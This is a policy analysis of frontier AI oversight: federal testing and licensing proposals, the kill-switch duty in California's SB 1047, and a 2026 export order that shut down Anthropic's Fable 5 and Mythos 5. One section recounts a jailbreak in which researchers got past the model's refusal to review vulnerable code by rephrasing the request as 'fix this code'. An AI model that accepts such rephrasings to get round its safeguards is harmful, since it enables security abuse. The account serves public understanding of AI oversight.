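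Some of these definitions are very broad. One form of loss of control is behavior contrary to an instruction from the model's designers or operators. Read literally, this would include a chatbot that writes three paragraphs when its operator asked for two. Another kind of incident is significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition and healthy labor markets. It is hard to see how a laboratory could test one model for that, and Carpenter and Ezell's doubts about measuring risk apply fully here. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) pointed out that the bill also provides no new money.

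On request, a developer would have to give the Department of Energy the materials the program needs, which could include the system's code, training data and weights. With the weights, government testers could study the model without the developer's filters and try training it further, as a thief might. But each transfer would create another copy to protect, and the bill sets no rules for how the department must store the weights or when it must delete them. The department does have experience handling secrets, and one of its nuclear laboratories, Los Alamos, was already running OpenAI's models on a classified network.

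**The bar on deployment.** Nobody could deploy a covered system for use in interstate or foreign commerce without complying with the two duties above, to take part and to provide materials. The bar does not depend on the test results, so a developer could receive a report of a serious danger and still release the model without breaking this law. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* described the bill as forcing developers to submit models for testing before release. The senators probably expected it to work that way, but no clause requires the tests to be finished first. The department might try to write such a requirement into its definition of "participation", which the bill leaves undefined.

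This is not approval regulation by Carpenter and Ezell's definition, because the testing and the veto are not connected. Chemical Facility Security News also concluded that the bill gave the department no actual power to oversee developers, but called it a de facto regulatory scheme that was certain to grow into an active one. That prediction has support in the bill, which would require the Secretary to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight within 360 days, with recommendations on licensing, and to update it every year. The program would also have to develop options for dealing with artificial superintelligence if it seemed likely to arise, including nationalization.

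Violating either the duties or the bar would cost a developer at least $1 million a day, with no upper limit. A year of violations at the minimum rate would cost $365 million. A developer that expected to earn $900 million from a model might accept that, so deterrence depends on courts setting penalties well above the minimum. The bill does not provide for a shutdown order or a recall.

As of June 2026, Legisletter's bill-tracking page *S. 2938* (2025) still listed no action after the bill's referral to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced. The bill will lapse when the current session ends in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. Several 2026 proposals would add a federal power to block a release, which the bill lacks.

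### What "deploy" covers

The bill defines "deploy" as an action by a covered developer to "release, sell, or otherwise provide access to" a system "outside the custody of the developer". The definition expressly includes publishing an open-source system.

Internal use does not count as deployment as long as the model stays in the developer's custody, so a company could use it for years to write code or do AI research without triggering the bar. The duty to take part might still apply, and it would let the government learn about the model and test it, which a deployment license alone would not. But the developer must be making the system for use in interstate or foreign commerce, and a company could argue that this excludes a model it never intends to offer to anyone. Even if that argument failed, the department could not order the company to stop using the model.

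A very literal reading of the definition might exclude hosted models, because their weights may never leave the developer's custody. A court would probably take the definition to mean access by outsiders, since otherwise the bill would not cover the most common kind of release. On that reading, the definition would have covered Claude Mythos Preview once the first partner company got access, but not while only Anthropic's own staff were using it.

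Publishing weights clearly falls under the definition of deployment, but the bar applies only to the developer's act of publishing, not to copies that other people have downloaded. Someone who puts an unmodified copy on a server might not be a covered developer, unless "owns" includes having a copy. The bar also doesn't cover theft of the weights, because the developer has not deployed them.

### Can a government enforce licenses?

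Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor reject licensing altogether in their essay *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*. They wrote it in the GPT-4 era, mainly to oppose proposals to let only licensed organizations build the most advanced models.

They argue first that malicious developers would simply not apply. To catch them, a government would have to monitor data centers for large training runs, including smaller and smaller data centers as training became cheaper. Training an image classifier to the same performance became 44 times cheaper between 2012 and 2019. Falcon, then one of the best open-source language models, took 60 days to train on 384 chips. Those 553,000 or so chip-hours would cost roughly $800,000 at the lowest rental price they quote and $2.3 million at the highest. Because bulk prices are lower, they estimate that a developer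 could do it for less than $1 million. They concede that a license requirement for the most powerful models might be easier to enforce, but for any given level of capability, it would delay its spread by a few years at most.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that licensing would make AI more dangerous by leaving it to a handful of companies. If thousands of apps depend on one model, a single security flaw exposes all of them. If many employers screen applicants with the same model, a person it rejects once may be rejected everywhere. The few companies would also decide what chatbots may say and could influence the opinions of millions of users. Narayanan and Kapoor consider the lobbying for licenses an attempt at regulatory capture, and would prefer that a diverse group of academics, companies and nonprofits build and evaluate advanced models.

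Supporters of licensing have a fairly good reply on enforcement at the frontier. Carpenter and Ezell note that companies that supply computing power may be able to detect the largest training runs, and that rising costs may leave only a few developers to supervise. The most expensive runs now cost hundreds of millions of dollars, far more than Falcon did. A deployment license is easier still to enforce against a commercial service, which has to advertise and collect payments. A few years' delay can also be useful. Anderljung and colleagues compare it to security researchers keeping a newly found flaw secret until the affected company has had time to fix it.

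None of this helps much once a capability has become cheap or when the developer is abroad. An American licensing requirement could keep the models of China's Moonshot AI, for example, out of American commercial services, but it could not keep their weights off the internet. Narayanan and Kapoor are right about this, but their argument is stronger against licensing as a permanent barrier than against licensing as a way to delay the newest capabilities.

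Supporters of licensing have a weaker reply to the concern about concentration. Anderljung and colleagues propose subsidies for small developers and suggest limits on regulators taking jobs at companies they supervised. Altman argued at the 2023 hearing that fewer companies at the leading edge would also be easier to watch. That may be true, but he has an interest in the argument because he runs one of those companies. The 2025 bill would reduce the burden by exempting everything below its computing threshold, and it would create no licenses that the Secretary could grant to favored companies.

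### The First Amendment

American licensing faces a further obstacle, because the First Amendment protects speech and courts have sometimes treated computer code as speech. Quartz raised the problem in its report on the 2023 hearing, *The executive behind ChatGPT called for Congress to regulate AI*. Mark and Scher (2025) reviewed the precedents in *Governing AI R&D* and concluded that licensing could survive in court if Congress designed it carefully. Mark and Scher belong to organizations concerned with AI risk and regard approval of models before release as sound policy.

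The leading case on whether code is speech is *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of State*. The government required a license to export Snuffle, an encryption program Bernstein had written. In the 1990s, a district court agreed with him that his code was a form of speech. The appeals court did not extend that protection to object code, which only machines read. The case never reached the Supreme Court and is not binding precedent.

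Mark and Scher think that weights resemble object code. The First Amendment likely does not protect weights, because they instruct a machine and do not convey one person's ideas to another, and nobody discusses a trillion parameters one by one. It probably does protect training algorithms, which engineers discuss and write in a language that other people can read.

A license could still restrict speech, because people use models to write. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect text that a person produces with a model, much as they protect expression made with other tools, and readers have a right to receive that text. A court might therefore treat a license for opening or publishing a model as an "administrative prior restraint", a requirement to get official permission before speaking. Such requirements are lawful if they have clear standards, prompt decisions and court review, and if the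 government bears the burden of justifying a refusal.

Courts would also ask whether the rule targets the content of speech. A content-neutral rule must be substantially related to an important government interest. Mark and Scher expect safety rules to meet that standard because courts have repeatedly upheld restrictions on what software does. A test that fails a model for giving instructions for a biological weapon might count as content-based, and the government would then have to show that the rule is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Mark and Scher cite *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) as support. In that case, the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training designated terrorist groups even in peaceful methods, without requiring proof that an attack was imminent.

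The government probably has more legal room to control model weights than to stop people from publishing research on how to make them, because courts presume that a direct ban on publication is unconstitutional unless the government can show "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. This is a prediction, since the Supreme Court has never decided whether software or the output of a language model is speech.

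The 2025 bill would be easier to defend than a full license, because no official could refuse a release over what a model might write. But the bill sets no deadline for finishing the tests, which would be a weakness if the department made developers wait for the results.

A full license for open weights would depend heavily on who bears the burden of proof. A drug company must prove that its product is safe, and an official deciding whether a developer may publish weights has good reason to ask for the same, since nobody can undo a mistaken approval. Congress could probably put that burden on the developer unless weights are speech, in which case the government would have to justify each refusal and the developer would be free to publish when the evidence was uncertain.

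## California's SB 1047 and its duty to be able to shut a model down

In 2024, the California legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of very large models to have a working means of shutdown before they started training. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced it that February, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September. The shutdown duty would have begun months before a deployment license could apply, so the bill should have avoided any problem that arises only because a kill switch comes too late.

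### What a developer would have needed before training

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) defines a "full shutdown" as stopping the training of a covered model and the operation of any covered models and derivatives that the developer controls. Before beginning to train a covered model, the developer would have had to be able to carry out a full shutdown promptly. It would also have needed reasonable protections against unauthorized access, including by skilled and well-funded attackers, and a published safety protocol that described when it would shut the model down. When carrying out a shutdown, it would have had to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure.

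Developers could choose how to build the shutdown switch, according to the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, which the bill's supporters circulated. A company that trains on its own cluster can always cut the power, so it would need little extra work to be physically able to shut a model down.

SB 1047 would also have placed requirements on the operators of large data centers. When a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, the operator would have had to check the customer's identity and be able to shut down whatever that customer was training or running. The rule would have applied to clusters capable of at least 10²⁰ operations per second. At that speed, a cluster would take 10⁶ seconds, or about 12 days, to perform the 10²⁶ operations that made a model large enough for the bill to cover.

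SB 1047 would have covered a model only if its training used more than 10²⁶ operations and that computing power cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. Further training a covered model would have created a new covered model if it used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations costing more than $10 million. In June 2024, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) estimated that the 10²⁶ threshold was roughly ten times the computing power used to train any existing model.

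From 2027, a state agency could have changed the bill's computing thresholds but not its dollar amounts, apart from inflation adjustments. The two main thresholds, 10²⁶ operations and $100 million, coincide at a price of $1 per 10¹⁸ operations. If computing became cheaper and that price halved, a training run of 10²⁶ operations would cost $50 million and fall outside the bill, however dangerous the resulting model was. The committee recognized this problem and noted that the legislature might have to change the cost threshold later.

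### Copies in other people's hands

The shutdown duty was much broader in the spring. The April 16 version of the bill defined a full shutdown as stopping a model, "including all copies and derivative models", on all computers in the "custody, control, or possession of a person". A "person" could be any individual, company or other nongovernmental group. Read literally, the clause would have required a developer that published its weights to be able to stop every private copy. No developer can do that, so the clause would have effectively banned publishing the weights of covered models.

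Wiener's first fix came on June 5, when the California Legislature narrowed the definition of a shutdown to computers held by the original developer or by the operator of a computing cluster. It also exempted models that people had received under a license the developer had not granted or negotiated individually. Open-weight models usually come with such a license, since anyone who accepts the standard terms may download them. MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* described the change as a response to open-source developers, who worried that only closed models could meet the shutdown requirement.

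The California Chamber of Commerce still found the exemption insufficient and hard to interpret. Two weeks later, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed replacing the whole definition. Its version listed the training of a covered model, "a covered model", and "all covered model derivatives controlled by a developer". The committee wanted to let developers put the switch in the hardware that trains or runs a model, and it assured the open-source community that downloaded models would not contain an "immutable kill switch".

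The committee also changed the bill to make developers responsible for exact copies they made of their own models. Earlier versions had counted these copies as derivatives, which were exempt from most of the bill, so a developer could have trained a model and escaped the rules by copying it to other machines.

Wiener thought this settled the matter. In *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024), he called the phrase "kill switch" "evocative but misleading" and wrote that the duty had only ever been meant for models within the developer's control. That may have been his intention, but the April wording did not make it clear. In August, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) replied in *Senate Bill 1047* (2024) that the new wording was still faulty, because it limited the duty to models within the developer's control only for derivatives, not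 for covered models themselves. The firm had a point about the grammar, but it is less certain that the flaw mattered in practice. The bill counted even an unmodified copy as a derivative, so a downloaded copy was arguably exempt already.

The version the legislature passed at the end of August removed the doubt by adding the same four words to the second item, which became "a covered model controlled by a developer".

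Those words exclude stolen copies as well as published weights. It is less clear whether they cover copies held by business partners, because the bill never defines "controlled". The April and June versions had included computers "remotely provided by agreement", which would cover rented servers, but the final version dropped the phrase. A court might have had to decide, for example, who controls a copy running on Amazon's Bedrock.

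### The objections, and what the amendments answered

Meta, which was then publishing the weights of its Llama models, opposed the bill, as did Google and OpenAI, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation* reported that more than 140 companies signed a critical letter from the startup investor Y Combinator. Many startups build on models they could never afford to train. Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* described their fear that companies like Meta would stop publishing weights to limit their liability.

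Academics were divided over the bill. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, argued that programmers would hesitate to build on models that somebody might switch off. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the most cited researchers in AI, endorsed the bill. By the time Li wrote in August, the committee's wording had largely addressed her concern for downloaded models, but it still applied to hosted ones. Andreessen Horowitz similarly warned that startups could suddenly lose access to a model they depended on, which is a risk with any effective kill switch.

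The firm also compared kill switches to encryption backdoors, which attackers can exploit as easily as regulators can. The bill didn't require a switch hidden in the weights, for which this objection would be serious. The objection is weaker against a company's ability to stop its own servers, which every hosted service already has. An attacker who took over the shutdown system could still cause an expensive outage.

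The firm also complained that nobody can know before training whether a model will be covered, so every developer would need a switch. This complaint was somewhat valid against the April text, which also covered models expected to perform as well as a 10²⁶-operation model from 2024. It was much weaker once the definition depended on computing power and cost, because a company about to spend $100 million on a training run presumably has a budget for it and so would know in advance whether the model would be covered.

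Limiting the shutdown duty did not satisfy everyone who wanted to publish weights, because other duties would still have applied. Before release, a developer would have had to take reasonable care to prevent the model and its derivatives from causing or materially enabling mass casualties, at least $500 million in damage from certain attacks or crimes, or comparable harm. It could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. Context Fund's *Analysis of the 7/3 Revision of SB 1047* objected that preventing other people's modifications would make large open models hard to develop or use in California. That overstates the final duty, which required reasonable care and not a guarantee, but a developer would still have had to consider what others might do with the weights before publishing them.

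### How early a law can act

Several duties in early versions of the bill required developers to know what a model could do before it existed. Developers could avoid most of the rules by certifying, before training, that a model would have no hazardous capabilities. The *CA SB 1047 AI bill coalition letter* (2024), published by the International Center for Law & Economics, objected to requiring such guarantees before training. The Chamber of Commerce called this a catch-22 because developers had to certify a model before training it, but needed to test the trained model to do so.

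The Assembly committee agreed that the exemption was confusing and removed it, so every covered developer would have to assess its model. In August, Wiener also moved the duty to specify particular tests from before training to before deployment. Calvin, who worked for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, explained in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that Wiener made this change because developers might not be able to specify the tests in advance.

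The shutdown and security duties still applied before training because a developer can build a switch and secure its servers without knowing what the model will be able to do. The developer can't decide whether the model is too dangerous to use until there is something to test.

SB 1047 would have applied earlier than most deployment controls. Its required assessment and its ban on unreasonable risk covered any use of a model that was not exclusively for training it, reasonably evaluating it or complying with the law. A company would have had to assess a finished model before its staff could use it to write ordinary code. Hawley and Blumenthal's 2025 bill would not bar such use. Under a rule like California's, Anthropic would have had to assess Claude Mythos Preview's potential for catastrophic harm before giving it to staff for everyday work in February 2026, provided that the model was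 large and expensive enough to be covered.

This answers much of the objection about harm before release. The security duty addresses theft, and the switch would let a company interrupt an agent that misbehaves during training, testing or internal work. But a shutdown could not undo damage the agent had already done.

The state would also have depended heavily on the developer's judgment. Wiener stressed that nobody would need permission to train or release a model. The developer would have written its own conditions for a shutdown, assessed the model and decided whether the risk was reasonable. It would have had up to 30 days after first using or releasing a model to send California's attorney general a statement of compliance. If the model's weights were public by then, an official who disagreed with the developer's assessment could no longer have stopped them from spreading.

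The June version of the bill expressly allowed courts to order a full shutdown, or the deletion of a model and its weights, in response to harm or an imminent threat. The August amendments weakened enforcement by removing both from the list of remedies. Courts could still have issued injunctions, and Future of Life Institute's *SB 1047 Media Advisory* (2024) emphasized that they could do so before any catastrophe, for example by requiring a developer to reduce a risk before continuing to sell access. Fines, however, required actual harm or an imminent threat to public safety, so a developer could not be fined just for never building the switch. The maximum fine for a first violation was 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, or $10 million if that computing power cost $100 million.

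### After publication

Suppose a developer assesses a model carefully, finds the risk acceptable and publishes the weights. A stranger then trains a copy to help with cyberattacks. The developer has no duty to be able to shut down that copy, because the copy is outside the developer's control. The stranger has no such duty either, unless the extra training was large enough to create a new covered model.

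SB 1047 treated a model that had been trained further as a new covered model only if the further training used nearly a third of the computing power needed for an original model to be covered. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection doubted that a developer could guarantee a model's safety across that much further training, and proposed letting regulators adjust the threshold. It cited OpenAI's guidance that a model's behavior begins to change after 50 to 100 training examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens. According to leaked and possibly unreliable figures, GPT-4's original training used 13 trillion tokens, 65 million times as many.

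The data center rule was the only part of the bill that might have stopped such a copy, but it applied only to customers using enough computing power to train a covered model. Running a copy takes far less, so a group with a few servers, rented or its own, would have stayed below the limit. The bill could have made a developer think harder before publishing a model, but it offered little beyond lawsuits afterwards.

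### The veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. He argued that its focus on the most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialized models might be as dangerous as the large ones it covered, or more dangerous (Office of the Governor of California, *SB 1047 Veto Message*, 2024). He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system, without considering whether the system was used in high-risk environments, for critical decisions or with sensitive data.

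Newsom did not include the shutdown clause among these reasons. His point about small models is a fair criticism of any fixed threshold. But his second point would mean regulating models later, because nobody knows before training where customers will use a general-purpose model. A rule based on where a model is used would also do nothing about theft. According to Courthouse News, Newsom agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major incident before acting.

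### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

Newsom signed Wiener's next bill, SB 53, in September 2025. It does not require developers to be able to shut a model down. Instead, large developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, which has to cover internal use of their models and explain how they protect unreleased weights from theft. Unlike SB 1047, SB 53 sets no minimum level of security and does not forbid a company to use a model that poses an unreasonable risk.

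New York's RAISE Act was originally closer to SB 1047. The version that the state legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing with legislators to rewrite it along the lines of SB 53. Like SB 53, the rewritten act does not require developers to be able to shut a model down, and it addresses internal use and the security of weights through the developer's published framework.

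Both laws can give officials earlier warning than a deployment license would, but neither gives them a kill switch. The AI Kill Switch Act revived the idea of a mandatory one in Congress. No state had required AI companies to pace the development of more powerful models until safety research caught up. In 2026, Wiener and the lawmakers behind the RAISE Act and a newer Illinois law asked the companies to agree to do so, with outsiders verifying that they did, according to the California State Senate's *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*.

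## The June 2026 export order that took Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline

On June 12, 2026, the US government got two frontier models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, switched off worldwide in one evening, without any law written for that purpose. The Commerce Department used export controls, the rules on what American companies may send abroad, to require Anthropic to get a license before any foreign national could use the models. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it disconnected everyone, and the license requirement worked as a kill switch.

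### June 9 to July 1

Anthropic released both models on June 9. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a few trusted partners for defensive security work. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had informed the government about the release several times and that officials had not objected (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

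On Thursday evening, Amazon called administration officials about a report in which its researchers described bypassing, or "jailbreaking", Fable's safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and hosts its models. At least five other companies called that evening or the next morning. An official told Axios that the administration then spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company was told in a 1 p.m. call to take both models down within 90 minutes and was given no details of the threat.

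A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Users had lost access by about 10 p.m., three days after Fable 5 became public.

On June 26, Lutnick sent a second letter, which Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes. It let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 again to its own foreign staff and to a list of approved organizations, including their foreign employees. The list had more than 100 US institutions, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026), and Lutnick could change it at any time. Fable 5 stayed blocked. On June 30, Lutnick dropped the license requirement for both models, and Fable 5 returned on July 1.

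Lutnick attached terms to lifting the controls. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) lists three commitments that Anthropic had made: to look for and address security risks, to report malicious activity, and to cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. The department could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments or if circumstances changed. Anthropic also promised government testers early access to its most capable new models and their safeguards, along with staff and computing power for the tests. No statute required any of these obligations, some of which applied to models Anthropic had not yet built.

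### How a license requirement became an off switch

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department control civilian goods, software and technology that also have military uses. A company must get a license from the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) before sending a controlled item to certain places or customers.

BIS usually sets these requirements in public rules, but it can also send a single company a private "is informed" letter saying that it now needs a license for a particular kind of export. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that such a letter takes effect immediately, without the public comment period that a new rule would need. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), Commerce has sent these letters fairly regularly to block sales of chips and chipmaking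 equipment to particular buyers in China. The letter to Anthropic covered every foreign national in the world, a breadth that Just Security calls unprecedented.

The order covered foreigners inside the United States through the "deemed export" rule. Under this rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. A foreign national here means anyone who is neither a citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. A Canadian engineer on a work visa in San Francisco would count, even if the engineer had helped build the model.

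Giving any such person access without a license could bring criminal as well as civil penalties, according to News Times (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut the models down for Americans too, although the letter did not require that. A company that had already verified its customers' citizenship could have kept serving some of them.

The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) examines the two legal grounds Lutnick cited. The first is a section of the 2018 act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert said Commerce had never used this power before, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The second is a regulation on exports that might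 end up with the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. That regulation is a strange basis for barring users in Canada or Japan, and Mayer Brown found no precedent for a worldwide requirement on these grounds.

Four House members, two from each party, raised similar doubts in a June 18 letter to Lutnick, published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026). They asked whether the department had followed the act's consultation and public notice process for emerging technologies, whether it had tested other companies' models against the same standard, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the order lifted.

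### Is answering a prompt an export?

Rozenshtein distinguishes three things that the government might have been trying to control, which are the model's weights, its outputs and access to it.

The weights fit export law best because they are the technology itself. Sending a copy abroad would be an export, and letting a foreign engineer in California handle a copy would probably be a deemed export. But users of a hosted model never receive the weights, so a control on weights would affect some of Anthropic's staff and almost none of its customers.

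The government briefly had such a control under the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025 and which added model weights to the list of controlled items. The Trump administration declined to enforce the rule and announced in May 2025 that it would rescind it, saying it would have stifled innovation. The rule covered weights, which nobody can recall once they have left the country, while the 2026 order restricted a service that its operator could switch off at any time.

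Outputs might count as technology if they contain information necessary to develop or use another controlled item, such as software for cyberattacks. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that this justifies the order, because Lutnick's letter named the models but not any outputs or the controlled items those outputs might help make.

The government's position is weakest on access. Someone who types a question into Fable 5 gets only text back, and Mayer Brown points to three BIS advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, under which using software remotely is not an export if no code or technology is transferred. BIS also explained in 2016 that merely potential access to a technology is not a "release" of it.

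In January 2026, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote use of controlled technology, but the bill had not become law by June. Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown both treat it as a sign that Commerce did not yet have this power. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive, since legislators sometimes pass a bill to clarify a power that an agency may already have.

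Commerce could reply that access can leak a model's capabilities even if the weights are never transferred. In distillation, a competitor sends a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Harvard Law Review responds that the deemed-export rule doesn't cover ordinary software's object code, although a skilled engineer can laboriously reconstruct source code from it. By the same reasoning, a chat session should not count as a release of the model just because distillation is possible. The comparison is less convincing if foreign laboratories already distill Anthropic's models, as the company has often warned.

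The regulations also exempt software that is already widely disseminated. Harvard Law Review considers this a plausible defense for Anthropic. The defense would presumably be stronger for a developer whose weights anyone can download, so this kind of order works better against hosted models, legally as well as practically.

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23, arguing among other things that the order exceeded the government's authority. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, long before such a case would normally reach a judgment. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose them, though no court had yet examined whether the government had that power.

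### What Amazon's researchers found

David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar and now co-chair of the president's council of science advisers, gave the administration's account on June 13. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), he wrote that a trusted partner had broken through the guardrails between Fable and Mythos's unrestricted hacking abilities. Sacks said the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and reluctantly turned to export controls after Amodei refused. Sacks thought any bypass that let people operate a cyberweapon had to be serious.

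In its own account, published the day before, Anthropic wrote that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the technique had found a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known.

Anthropic showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, who heads the security company Luta Security. According to her description, relayed by Fortune (2026), the researchers gave Fable code with known vulnerabilities and asked it to review the code for security issues, but it refused. When they asked it to "fix this code" instead, it wrote patches, which they manually turned into scripts. According to the think tank CEPA (2026), they had also planted flaws in some new code for the test.

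In later tests, Anthropic found that its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities. In one case, Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do that too, including the small Haiku 4.5.

Anthropic had deliberately set Fable 5's filters too strictly, so the model refused requests that weaker models accept. The filters block clearly harmful requests, ambiguous ones, and a wide band of probably harmless ones that the company calls a safety margin. A minor jailbreak gets the model to answer requests in the safety margin, but not dangerous ones. A universal jailbreak would unlock a whole class of harmful behavior, and nobody had found one for Fable 5 by June 30.

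Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook, made a similar distinction in an interview with Hendrix (2026), *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos*. Amazon had got Fable to find individual flaws and write individual demonstrations. Mythos stands out for searching an enormous program for hours and then combining the flaws it finds into a complete working attack. Stamos saw no claim from Amazon that Fable had done this.

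The public evidence on the technical question favors Anthropic, but much of it comes from the company or an expert it chose, and the government published none of its own. The government may also have had other reasons for the order. Tom's Hardware cites a report that the White House suspected a China-linked group of gaining access to Mythos. Anthropic answered that officials had not mentioned this in their conversations about the jailbreak. Froman's *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* mentions another theory, that Anthropic had angered the White House by sharing a powerful version with a South Korean telecommunications company. Some observers suspected revenge for Anthropic's refusal earlier in the year to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

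It is harder to judge whether Anthropic turned down a reasonable request, because the two sides disagree about what officials asked for and when. Within 18 days, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, which supports the government's side by showing that the flaw was fixable. But the company could hardly have done that in 90 minutes, and the new filter also interrupts harmless coding work more often.

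### What stopped and what didn't

Within five hours of receiving the letter, Anthropic withdrew a model it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. This is the best evidence so far that a government can stop a hosted model quickly, even if its developer objects.

The order also restricted use inside the company more than a deployment license would, because it barred Anthropic's foreign employees from using the models or working on them. Rozenshtein pointed out that this might exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. Anthropic's American employees could still use both models. Restricting access by nationality is a poor control on internal use, because the danger there depends on what the model is doing and who is monitoring it.

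Anthropic still had the weights, so it could restore Fable 5 the day after the controls ended. If anyone had stolen a copy before June 12, the shutdown would not have affected that copy.

The order did not affect other companies' models either. In *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, Mozilla's chief technology officer, Krikorian, compares results from a simulated cyberattack run by the UK's AI Security Institute. GPT-5.5 completed it in two of ten attempts and the earlier Mythos Preview in three, a difference too small to mean much. Around the time of the ban, the Chinese companies Moonshot AI and Z.ai released the open-weight models Kimi K2.7-Code and GLM-5.2. Krikorian concedes that this does not prove parity with Mythos, and thinks the order created some friction and gained some time.

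Anthropic claimed only that other models could do what Amazon had demonstrated. It still describes Mythos 5 as better than any other model at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Keeping Mythos 5 away from attackers would therefore have been worthwhile, but Anthropic was already restricting it to trusted partners, and the order ended those partners' access.

### The cost to defenders and foreign users

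More than 80 security executives and experts asked the administration to lift the restrictions in an open letter that Stamos organized. Krikorian reports that the Firefox team had already fixed 271 bugs found with Mythos Preview in a single release. By late May, Anthropic had disclosed 1,596 bugs across 281 open-source projects, but developers had patched only 97 of them, about 6%. With such a backlog, two or three weeks without new discoveries may not have mattered much. Losing help with repairs would have mattered more, and Amazon's prompt had asked Fable to repair code.

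The shutdown did less damage because Fable was so new that companies hadn't had time to build it into critical systems, which Stamos thought was lucky. If Anthropic had suddenly withdrawn the older Opus 4.8, he said, systems would have failed around the world, because most companies have no tested substitute. A kill switch therefore does the least damage just after a release, when officials have the least evidence about how people are using the model.

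Foreign governments and companies lost access because of a dispute they had no part in. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* reported that Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, wrote that a nation dependent on others for its technology "can be unplugged overnight". The US government has the same worry about its own suppliers. A week before the order, a presidential memorandum had told national security agencies to make sure that no company could disable an AI system American forces depend on.

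Froman, the president of the Council on Foreign Relations, expects foreign users to choose between American models they could lose at any time and somewhat less capable open models, most of them Chinese. Stamos mentioned advice to keep an open-weight model as a backup. These predictions came within weeks of the order, and it is too early to know how many customers will leave. If many do, each use of the kill switch will move more work to models without a kill switch.

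### Licensing without a licensing law

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argued that the administration had imposed licensing without calling it that. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) concedes that no single step amounts to licensing but argues that the steps together do.

In May, Google, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to let the Commerce Department evaluate new models before release (Washington Examiner, *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government*, 2026). On June 2, President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It gave agencies 60 days to create a classified test of models' hacking abilities and a voluntary framework for developers. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were capable enough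 to be "covered frontier models". Developers could then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and could work with officials to choose those partners. The lobbying firm BGR (2026) reported that a May draft had allowed up to 90 days and that some in the industry had wanted 14.

This review would come earlier than a license for general release, because it takes place before outsiders get even limited access. But it is voluntary for developers, and the order expressly does not authorize any mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

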